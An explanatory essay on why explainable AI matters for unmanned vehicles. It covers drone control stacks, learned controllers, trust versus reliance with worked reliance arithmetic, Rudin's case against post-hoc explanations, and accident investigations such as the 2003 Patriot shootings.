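# Why autonomous control of unmanned vehicles needs explainable AI

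## Unmanned vehicles, learned controllers and explanations

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, surface vessel or underwater vehicle that operates without anyone on board controlling it. Examples include delivery drones, driverless taxis, robot patrol boats and the torpedo-shaped craft that survey the sea floor. A remote operator is usually responsible for the vehicle. The operator sets its task, watches it and can intervene, sometimes for several vehicles at once. Control software turns the operator's instructions into commands for the motors. Engineers once wrote nearly all of this software as explicit rules. They now also build learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error. Nobody, including the engineers, can find the reasons for a particular action just by reading a learned controller. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries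 to provide those reasons.

People most want an explanation when something goes wrong. Jackson and Cooper (2026), in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, reported that on 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to a backyard in Huntington Woods, outside Detroit, and then crashed. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reported that it had hit power lines and a garage. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, opened an investigation.

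A milder, invented case is more useful for explaining the basic ideas. A delivery drone on its way to a house swerves eight metres to the left, passes over a neighbour's garden, and returns to its route. Nothing breaks, but several people want to know why the drone swerved.

### The control stack

Most drones that navigate by camera work in three stages, as *FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes. Perception uses camera images and other sensor readings to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it. Planning uses that estimate to compute a collision-free path, and low-level control sets the motor speeds that keep the drone on that path. A swerve could start in any of the three stages. Perception may have classified a shadow as a tree, the planner may have set a path too far around a real tree, or the low-level controller may have failed to hold the path in a gust. Someone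 watching the drone could not tell which of these had happened.

In the older approach, the planner makes a local map, describes the route as a smooth curve and solves an optimisation problem that balances smoothness, distance from obstacles and what the aircraft can physically fly. Li and colleagues count interpretability among the main strengths of this approach. Neural networks can now replace any part of the stack. Some only detect objects, some go straight from an image to the next waypoint without a map, and others turn the drone's estimated motion into motor commands. An "end-to-end" network covers everything from sensor to motor. Li and colleagues see difficulties in interpreting such a network, enforcing hard safety limits and moving the software to a different aircraft.

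Commercial drones combine learned and conventional components. Amazon says its MK30 delivery drone uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, while a separate computer monitors the main flight control algorithm and can hand over to a backup controller that brings the drone home. An older Amazon statement, *A drone program taking flight*, describes checking the landing area with "explainable stereo vision" in parallel with trained detectors. Stereo vision calculates distance from the shift between two camera views, using geometry that an engineer can check by hand. The same statement lists wires among the hardest things to detect in low flight.

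Low-level control has changed less. PX4, an open-source autopilot, added a learned controller in version 1.17, but the project describes it as meant for research and bench testing, not as a replacement for the production controller. An unexplained swerve by a delivery drone today is therefore more likely to come from a learned detector than from a learned motor controller.

### Policies and reinforcement learning

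The core of a learned controller is its policy, the function that turns what the vehicle senses into an action. If *s* is the state (position, speed, perhaps a camera image) and *a* is the action, the policy π gives *a* = π(*s*). A policy can instead give a probability for each possible action (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts π so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

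$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\big]$$

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the first step, *r*₁ for the second, and so on up to the last step, *T*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the flights the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *RAPTOR*, a project on drone control (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), sets γ to 0.99. At 100 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for less than 1 per cent.

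He, Nabil and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, trained a policy to fly a drone to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Ten times a second, the policy took in a depth image and six numbers describing the goal and the drone's motion. It then output a horizontal speed, a vertical speed and a turning rate, which a conventional low-level controller carried out. The reward was 10 points for reaching the goal. Otherwise, the policy gained points for progress and lost them for, among other things, coming within five metres of an obstacle. After 200,000 steps in simulation, it reached the goal in about three flights out of four.

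A reward function like this one explains why such a drone swerves at all, because in training the drone lost points for getting close to obstacles. It doesn't answer the neighbour's question, since it doesn't show which part of the image the network treated as an obstacle on this flight, or whether anything was there.

### Tracing a decision

An engineer can answer such questions about a classical controller step by step. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* sets out a chain of small calculations. The first multiplies the position error by a fixed number, called a gain, to get a desired velocity, and caps it at MPC_XY_VEL_MAX. The next compares the desired velocity with the actual velocity to get a desired acceleration. Further steps turn that into thrust and tilt, tilt into a rotation rate, and rotation into commands for each motor.

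Suppose the flight log shows that the wanted velocity pointed along the route all through the swerve while the actual velocity pointed left. The planner is then in the clear, and the engineer looks further down. Where PX4 converts acceleration into thrust it serves the vertical direction first, and horizontal thrust can be no more than

$$\sqrt{T_{\max}^2-T_z^2}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the thrust limit and $T_z$ the vertical thrust. If the limit is 1 and staying aloft with a heavy parcel takes 0.8, then 0.6 remains for everything else. A gust that needs 0.7 will push the drone sideways. That is a complete reason. It names a rule, a parameter and a remedy: lighter parcels, or no flights in such wind.

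The experimental neural network controller described in PX4's *Neural Networks* replaces this whole chain. It takes 15 numbers (position error, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation) and returns four, one force for each motor, so there is no desired velocity or tilt to look up. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) report similar tracking performance, so the way the aircraft flies gives little indication of which kind of controller it uses.

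These networks are tiny by current standards. The one in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) has 17 inputs, two layers of 64 units and four outputs, for a total of 5,572 adjustable numbers. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. An engineer could log every multiplication during the swerve, but the log would not contain the reason for it. No single weight stands for wind or for a thrust limit, and changing one weight in the first layer slightly changes all four motor outputs.

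Engineers can still learn something about such a network by experiment. The controller of Eschmann and colleagues has only 2,084 parameters. They trained 1,000 "teacher" policies by reinforcement learning, each on a different simulated drone, and then trained the small network to imitate them all. Although nobody programmed the network to estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, a linear formula fitted to its internal values accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in that ratio. When some real drones bobbed slowly up and down under this controller, the team suspected that velocity readings were arriving late. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying those readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds, which supported their explanation without any need to examine the network's weights.

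Engineers accept the opacity of learned systems for their practical benefits. The same network of 2,084 parameters flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without retuning, whereas a classical controller often needs retuning after a change of propeller. It is less clear whether learned controllers also fly better. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) found that earlier comparisons could be misleading, since the classical controller may have lost only because it was poorly tuned. *Aerial Inspection Behaviors via RL-based Quadrotor Control for Under-canopy Forest Environments* (2026) still calls the classical methods strong baselines. The case for learning is stronger in perception, the part of the stack that is hardest to interpret, because trained detectors cope with difficult light and texture that defeat hand-written ones.

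### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here is information that tells a particular person why the system acted, or what it will do next and when it will fail. This definition follows one from an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which Sanneman and Shah (2022) also adopt in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*. They sort explanations by what a person needs to know, using categories from research on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the drone, the "what" is that it moved eight metres left at a particular second. The "why" might be that it misclassified a crane's shadow as an obstacle. The "what next" is that it will do the same at the next crane in low sun.

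There are two ways to find out why a controller acts as it does. An interpretable controller runs in a form that a person can read, such as a small decision tree or a short set of rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the controller is trained. *TREX* (2026) also distinguishes explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a single swerve, and a global one covers the policy's general behaviour. Sanneman and Shah point out that a system can be open to inspection and still be too complex for its users to understand. A decision tree with ten thousand branches would be an example.

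Post-hoc explanations may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the action. For example, a method might highlight a power line in the drone's camera image, and the operator might find this convincing because drones should avoid power lines. If the network actually reacted to the crane's shadow, the explanation is plausible but wrong, and an engineer who acts on it will repair the wrong thing. An interpretable controller avoids this mismatch because its readable form is the program that runs, but the mismatch can still occur in a learned detector that supplies the controller's input.

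In studies of operators, transparency means how much of a system's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty its display shows. A display can be highly transparent in this sense even if everything it shows is unfaithful to the system.

### Trust and reliance

People often justify explanations by saying that they build trust, but the word covers two things that researchers measure differently. Trust is what an operator reports, typically on a questionnaire, while reliance is what the operator does, such as letting a vehicle complete a swerve or taking over. An operator watching six drones may rely on one she distrusts because she has no time to control it herself.

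Confusion between trust and reliance is easy to find. *Why did the Robot do That?* (2017), a research poster from Carnegie Mellon University, describes "neglect tolerance", the length of time users will look away from a robot before checking it again, as a widely used measure of trust. But looking away is a behaviour, so it is a measure of reliance. The poster's claim that people watch a robot less as it becomes more predictable was a hypothesis. Even if it holds, less watching is an improvement only if the robot works well enough to need less supervision.

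Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. If the drone's swerves are justified 95 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at dusk, an operator who is always 90 per cent confident in them may be close to the drone's average but will be far too confident at dusk. Sanneman and Shah therefore argue that the goal should be trust that leads to appropriate use, rather than higher trust.

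Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting the system's decision when it is wrong, as when the operator lets the drone swerve towards a wire. Underreliance is rejecting the decision when it is right, as when the operator overrides a swerve that was avoiding a real kite string. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept the drone's decisions will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so a study that counts only underreliance can make such an explanation look useful.

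### Who asks, and when

How much an explanation can help an operator depends on the operator's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each critical action. With a human on the loop, the vehicle acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the US military's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons, and shows that the hardware does not determine which applies. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage a target.

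An operator in the loop has time to read an explanation before approving an action, because the vehicle waits for the decision. When the human is on the loop, the vehicle acts without waiting for approval. The delivery drone's swerve may last two or three seconds, so an explanation of its cause would arrive after the drone had returned to its route. A warning of what the drone is about to do is more useful to the supervisor.

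People other than operators also have questions. He and colleagues distinguished non-expert users, who want to know why the drone turned right and not left, from designers, who want to improve the network. Oversight is the ability of responsible people to approve, watch, correct, stop and later review a system, and it involves more people than these groups. In the table, the commander is whoever decides to send the vehicle and answers for the mission. In a delivery firm, this is the manager of flight operations. The certifier is the official or assessor who approves the vehicle for use.

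| Who asks | When | Question about the swerve | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Mostly during the mission | Is it avoiding something real, and must I step in? | A symbol or a few words, within a second or two |
| Commander | Before and after | In what places and weather does it do this, and should it fly today? | Tested limits in plain terms |
| Engineer | Before release, and after a fault | Which input and which part of the stack caused it? | Logs, experiments on the network, local and global explanations |
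| Certifier | Before approval, and after major changes | What evidence shows that swerves stay within safe bounds? | Test results and an argument that links them to the design |
| Investigator | After | What did the system detect and do, in what order, and who could have prevented it? | A time-stamped record and a faithful account of the cause |
| Bystander | After | Why was it over my garden, and who answers for it? | A short, honest statement from a named company |

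One explanation cannot serve everyone. An investigator has months and wants every detail, while an operator has only seconds. Sanneman and Shah warn that excessive or irrelevant information can confuse people, add to their workload and make the human and the machine perform worse together.

People who call for explainable unmanned vehicles have five purposes in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

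1. Supervising in real time. Operators with explanations should notice trouble sooner and intervene better, without falling behind on their other work.
2. Calibrating reliance. They should accept the vehicle's actions more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.
3. Finding faults before release. Engineers and certifiers should catch defects, such as a detector that reacts to shadows, that ordinary testing misses.
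4. Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility. A company should be able to show a regulator or a court what its vehicle did and why, and an investigator should be able to tell a design fault from an operator's mistake.
5. Winning acceptance. Soldiers, customers and neighbours should be readier to use the vehicles or live alongside them. Surveys can measure this fairly easily, but a reassuring account can win people over whether or not it is true.

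## The argument that operators need explanations

The best-known case for explaining autonomous vehicles to their operators came from DARPA, which conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the programme's software toolkit site, XAITK. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's call for research proposals, attributed the need for explanations to the success of machine learning. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a printout of their inferences could serve as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real conditions. Learned systems worked much better, but nobody could read their internal representations in the same way. DARPA concluded that users would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these systems.

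### DARPA's case

DARPA had two users in mind. One was an intelligence analyst sorting through items that an algorithm had flagged. The other was a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how and when the armed forces should use it. Real conditions often differ from those the designers planned for, and commanders find missions that nobody foresaw. Past tests can't show whether the vehicle is fit for a job they didn't cover, so DARPA argued that the operator needs to know why the system decides as it does.

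In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, programme manager David Gunning listed six things such a user wants to know: why the system acted, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. If a delivery drone swerves, for example, the user might ask why it didn't stop and hover instead.

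The autonomy half of the programme asked researchers to use reinforcement learning to train a simulated vehicle to fly missions. The vehicle's software would then explain its behaviour in an after-action review, and the operator would decide which future tasks to delegate to it. In RESCHU, one of the simulators DARPA suggested, a person supervises several unmanned vehicles of different kinds. DARPA wanted explanations of the decisions that matter to a mission and had little interest in explanations of low-level motor control.

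By November 2017, eleven teams were building explainable systems, six of them working at least partly on autonomy. They could redesign deep networks so that the internal features matched things people can name, or train interpretable models from the start. They could also experiment on a finished black box, a system whose workings people cannot follow, and build a simpler model that approximates it. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

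DARPA's call begins by stating that explainable AI will be "essential", but in its testing plan the agency allowed that explanations might affect performance "positively or negatively". Users would carry out tasks with the explanations available, and the evaluator would compare them with users of existing systems and a basic display.

### From explanation to better use

The argument relies on a chain of causes in which explanations improve the operator's understanding, understanding makes her trust appropriate, and appropriate trust leads her to use the vehicle better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), includes the psychology team's diagram of this chain. In the diagram, an explanation may at first produce either trust or mistrust, which later gives way to appropriate trust.

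An explanation improves understanding only if it is faithful and the operator can follow it. The operator's own opinion is a poor guide to whether the explanation has worked. She may find a drone's explanation about a crane's shadow perfectly clear and still be surprised when the drone swerves at the next crane. DARPA planned to ask users how clear and useful they found the explanations, but also to have them predict what the system would do next, which is a much better test. Turek, Gunning's successor, summarised studies with 12,700 participants in *Explainable AI (XAI)* and reported that the work of interpreting explanations can also hinder people's performance. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, came to think that explanations need close tailoring to their scenario.

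Operators may also get out of the habit of checking a fairly good vehicle's explanations by the time a bad one comes along. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Most of what a good vehicle does looks sensible, so most of its explanations will accompany actions that the operator already accepts.

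Understanding doesn't automatically produce calibrated trust either. An operator can understand a single decision perfectly without knowing how often the system gets such decisions wrong. Ten sound explanations of why a drone swerved at midday are little help in judging how reliable it will be at dusk. For that, the operator needs to know the conditions in which the drone fails most often, and she could learn them from a table of test results without any explanation of the network's reasoning.

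The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from trust to use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A busy operator may rely on a drone she distrusts, and another may trust his drone but take over anyway because he will have to answer for a crash. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that leaves out trust, under which a person relies appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

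### The arithmetic of reliance

A small formula shows why that difference matters. Suppose a vehicle proposes one of two options, such as continuing or turning back, and the operator accepts or rejects the proposal. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is right, *a* the rate at which she accepts right proposals, and *r* the rate at which she rejects wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are right is

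$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides. This works when there are only two options, because rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. With three possible routes, the operator could reject a bad one and pick another bad one, so the formula would overstate the operator's accuracy.

The table compares an operator who accepts everything with three who receive different kinds of explanation. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

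| Operator | *a* | *r* | Accuracy if *p* = 0.75 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Has an explanation that helps her tell right from wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.8625 | 0.9325 |
| Has an explanation that is merely persuasive | 1 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.955 |
| Has an explanation that makes her suspicious | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.705 |

When the vehicle is right three times in four, an operator with a discriminating explanation decides correctly with probability 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.8625, well above the 0.75 of the vehicle alone. The suspicious operator catches four out of five of the vehicle's errors, more than anyone else in the table, but still does worse than someone who accepts every proposal. Right proposals are three times as common as wrong ones, so she loses more correct decisions by rejecting 30 per cent of the right proposals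 than she gains by catching errors.

In general, an operator improves on the vehicle only when she corrects more decisions than she spoils:

$$(1-p)\,r>p\,(1-a)$$

As vehicles get better, explanations have to help the operator discriminate more sharply between right and wrong proposals, or she will do worse than the vehicle would alone. At *p* = 0.75, her rate of rejecting wrong proposals has to be more than three times her rate of rejecting right ones. At *p* = 0.95, it has to be more than nineteen times as high, and the discriminating explanation that was so useful with the weaker vehicle makes the results slightly worse than having no operator. With these values of *a* and *r*, the operator stops helping when the vehicle is right about 92 per cent of the time.

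The persuasive explanation is dangerous in a different way, because it can raise accuracy while making the operator worse at catching errors. If, without any explanation, she accepts 85 per cent of right proposals and rejects 40 per cent of wrong ones, her accuracy is 0.7375. In this example, the persuasive explanation raises it to 0.775, but she now accepts 90 per cent of wrong proposals, up from 60 per cent. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues want researchers to report reliance and accuracy together.

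Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Accepting a wrong action may fly the vehicle into a power line, while rejecting a right one may only delay a parcel. Suppose a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does 10. Over 100 decisions with the weaker vehicle, the operator with the discriminating explanation accepts 10 wrong proposals and rejects 3.75 right ones, for a total harm of 103.75. The suspicious operator accepts 5 wrong proposals and rejects 22.5 right ones, for a total of 72.5. She has the worst accuracy in the table but the best result under this weighting, so whether suspicion is a fault depends on which mistakes the mission can tolerate.

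Real people have shown similar patterns, though in decision tasks unrelated to vehicles. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI as a "Devil's Advocate", which reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, however well the AI performed. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw predicted outcomes followed 83.8 per cent of correct recommendations but overrode only 29.1 per cent of incorrect ones. Seeing the outcomes led people to follow more recommendations of both kinds, and in these preliminary results the two effects offset each other, so accuracy stayed about the same. If a vehicle with *p* = 0.75 had operators like these, the formula would give 0.70, less than the vehicle achieves alone.

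Both *a* and *r* are hard to measure. An operator who lets a drone turn back may be relying on it, or she may have wanted to turn back anyway, and simple counts of agreement don't distinguish the two (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating acceptance only for cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision first, and that people asked to do so may cling to their first answer. Someone watching a moving vehicle usually makes no such decision, so researchers would need to measure an explanation's effect by comparing operators who received one with similar operators who didn't.

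### The time limit

The formula assumes that the operator has time to decide, and often she doesn't. Consider a drone that flies at 15 metres per second and detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead. It will arrive in two seconds. Some of that time goes on sending a picture to the operator and a command back, and some on braking. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *b* the braking deceleration and *L* the total link delay, the time left for a person to think is

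$$t=\frac{d}{v}-\frac{v}{2b}-L$$

If the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the link delay is 0.3 seconds, both plausible round numbers, the operator has 2 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 seconds. People read about four words a second, so that is enough time to read about one word. To give the operator five seconds, the drone would have to detect the obstacle from about 100 metres away.

Better wording will not fix this, because the drone has to avoid the obstacle by itself, and even a stop button gives the operator very little control over a single swerve.

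The limit depends on the decision as well as on the vehicle. A patrol boat that moves at 5 metres per second and detects an anchored ship a kilometre away has more than three minutes, enough time to display a planned change of course and the reason for it. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an underwater vehicle usually communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. At a range of three kilometres, a question and its answer take four seconds in transit alone, and acoustic links carry little data, so the operator has to depend mostly on what she knew before the dive.

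*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon, starts from the same constraint, that military operators in fast-moving situations have neither the time nor the tools to study a system's inner workings. The researchers still want explanations, but in concepts the operator already uses. Their example is target recognition, where software picks out possible aircraft in satellite images and an analyst checks them. The analyst has more time to check an image than a vehicle's operator has to react to an obstacle.

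For a fast vehicle, the useful explanations are mostly about its broader behaviour rather than single manoeuvres. Before a flight, the operator can learn the vehicle's limits, for example that its detector is unreliable in low sun. During the flight, she can follow its current goal and next intended step, such as heading home because the battery is low. Afterwards, she can review what it did and decide whether to send it on the same job again. DARPA designed its autonomy task around that last decision. Its argument for explanations is much stronger for choosing missions than for supervising manoeuvres, although people often cite supervision when they call for explainable vehicles.

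### Can proven reliability replace explanation?

If a drone has a long record of safe flights, an operator might reasonably ask why she should care about the reasons for its decisions. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works, because trials have shown what it does, and people ride in lifts without understanding the control system. Stramandinoli and colleagues accept this argument for systems that work without human intervention, from toasters to satellite navigation, but insist on interpretability where a person has to make safety-critical decisions with the machine. The arithmetic above strengthens the operator's objection, since a person who intervenes in the work of a very reliable vehicle can easily make things worse.

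Reliability is hard to prove. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a drone fails on no more than one flight in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, assuming failures are independent. Those flights also have to resemble future ones, which was DARPA's point about missions that nobody had anticipated. The reliability figure alone doesn't show which changes in conditions will matter.

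Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their network was picking up the word "portable" on x-ray images, which identified the type of x-ray machine rather than anything inside the patient. Such a network can score well while the equipment stays the same, but its accuracy can drop sharply when a hospital buys new machines. Similarly, a drone detector that has learned to treat dark stripes as obstacles could pass thousands of test flights over suburbs and fail at the first building site. Software also changes more often than drugs do, and after each update to a learned controller, it is unclear how much the earlier flights still count.

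Still, the objection holds against part of DARPA's case. Three of Gunning's six questions concern when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. For familiar conditions, good test data, broken down by weather, light and terrain, is enough to answer those without examining how the network works internally. The remaining questions, about why the system acted and how to correct it, matter most to engineers and investigators. An operator needs those answers mainly when she must judge a situation the tests didn't cover.

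### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shares DARPA's worry about opaque systems but rejects the most common remedy, which is to attach explanations to models that people can't understand. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should instead build models that people can understand directly.

Her main argument is that post-hoc explanations are not faithful to the model they explain. Such an explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. If a fleet of drones swerved 200 times a day, 20 of the explanations would be false. Even a model that matched every output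 could give a false explanation, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. An explanation model might predict every swerve from the time of day when the real detector was reacting to the length of shadows. The engineer would also have two models to troubleshoot.

Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must perform worse. In its call, DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a chart in which deep learning scored high for accuracy and low for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin objected that the chart had no units and no data behind it, and Gunning's slides label the explainability axis "notional". When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped her team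 find errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more. She also compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether people will be arrested again, with a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. The two were about equally accurate on data from one Florida county.

Readable models take more work to find. The training program has to search for a model *f* that keeps both the error and the size small:

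$$\min_f\;\big[\text{error}(f)+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\big]$$

Here λ is the penalty for complexity. If it is 0.01, the program adds another rule only when the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. This kind of search can be extremely hard for a computer, and experts have to choose inputs that are meaningful to people. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. She suggests that regulators could ban black boxes wherever an equally good interpretable model exists, or at least make companies report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

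Rudin's evidence applies better to some parts of an unmanned vehicle than to others. It comes mostly from tables of data in which each column has a meaning. A program that decides whether to continue a mission may have similar inputs, such as battery charge, wind speed and distance to home, and there a short set of rules could compete with a neural network. A camera supplies millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she believes designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Small differences in accuracy may also compound in control, as they don't in classification, because a controller's mistake changes the vehicle's position and everything it senses next.

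### Persuasion without information

The most worrying objection is that explanations may change what operators do without helping them to judge. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people follow an AI more, or less, whether or not it was right. DARPA's programme allowed for this possibility by inviting methods such as story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which are not guaranteed to be faithful to that reasoning.

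Explanations based on real measurements can mislead people too. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why the network might label it a Siberian husky and the other why it might label it a flute. The maps look almost the same because both highlight the dog's outline. So a map that correctly highlighted a cable would not show whether the drone had recognised the cable or mistaken it for a road marking.

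Defenders of explanation can reply that these are failures of particular methods, and that researchers know how to detect them. A display could include the evidence for the options the vehicle rejected, which would answer Gunning's "why not" question. If the husky map and the flute map appeared side by side, nobody would take either as strong proof. There is also some evidence that changing the format can help. In *Beyond Recommender*, an "Analyzer" that supported people's decisions without directly recommending an answer reduced both overreliance and underreliance when the AI performed poorly.

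The reply puts the burden of proof on whoever supplies the explanation. A trial in which the vehicle always behaves correctly can measure only *a*, and an explanation that is merely persuasive will score very well in it. To measure *r*, the experimenters have to include wrong actions, generate explanations for them the same way as for the correct ones, and count how many of the wrong actions the operators stop.

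## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators establish what a system did, what the people in charge of it knew, and when they knew it, so their reports can show whether a lack of explanation contributed to an accident. That lack can take three forms. A display may be missing, so the operator can't see what the system has concluded, which mode it is in or what it will do next. A record may be missing, so investigators can't establish afterwards what the system did or what people saw. Or a reason may be missing, so nobody can say why the model produced that output from those inputs, even though the record is complete.

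Suppose a delivery drone swerves. If the operator's screen doesn't show that the drone has detected an obstacle, a better screen can fix the problem. If the drone keeps no log, a data recorder can fix that. Research into explaining learned models is needed only if the log shows, for example, that the detector labelled a shadow as a tree and the engineers can't find out why.

Four well-documented accidents support better displays and records more clearly than they support that research.

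| Accident | Software involved | Who supervised it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Programmed rules | Crew in a ground control station | Display |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Programmed rules | Ground crews and a battalion headquarters | Display, and part of the record |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Object classifier, probably learned; explicit rules for predicting paths and braking | Operator in the driver's seat | Display, though the operator wasn't watching the road |
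| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Learned prediction of movement; built-in pull-over after a collision | Remote staff, with nobody on board | Record of what the staff saw |

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Like the operator of an unmanned vehicle, its crew supervises software that can act faster than people can. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

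The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how Patriot misidentified it. The software compared the aircraft's flight profile with programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. These criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power.

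Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, got no answer to the IFF challenge and fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

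The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses in both countries, so it could identify the rule at fault and recommend narrower criteria. One important detail, how long the crew had to decide, is still in dispute. The inquiry put it at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put it at less than ten seconds.

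A fuller display might have shown the crew that the software had matched the track to a broad, generic profile that a descending aircraft could also fit. They could have used that information with a minute to decide, but hardly with less than ten seconds. Even a short hesitation could have mattered, because the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

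The Tornado's cockpit had a simpler display problem, in that some power failures in the IFF equipment might not trigger a warning there. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the aircrew could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure. A warning light can do this without explaining anyone's reasoning.

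Before the second shooting, commanders had tried to prevent a repeat of the first by telling units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference created a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

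The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A message that the system would fire on this track as soon as the launchers were made ready might well have prevented the shooting. It would have explained what the system was about to do, and a simple check of two settings could have produced it.

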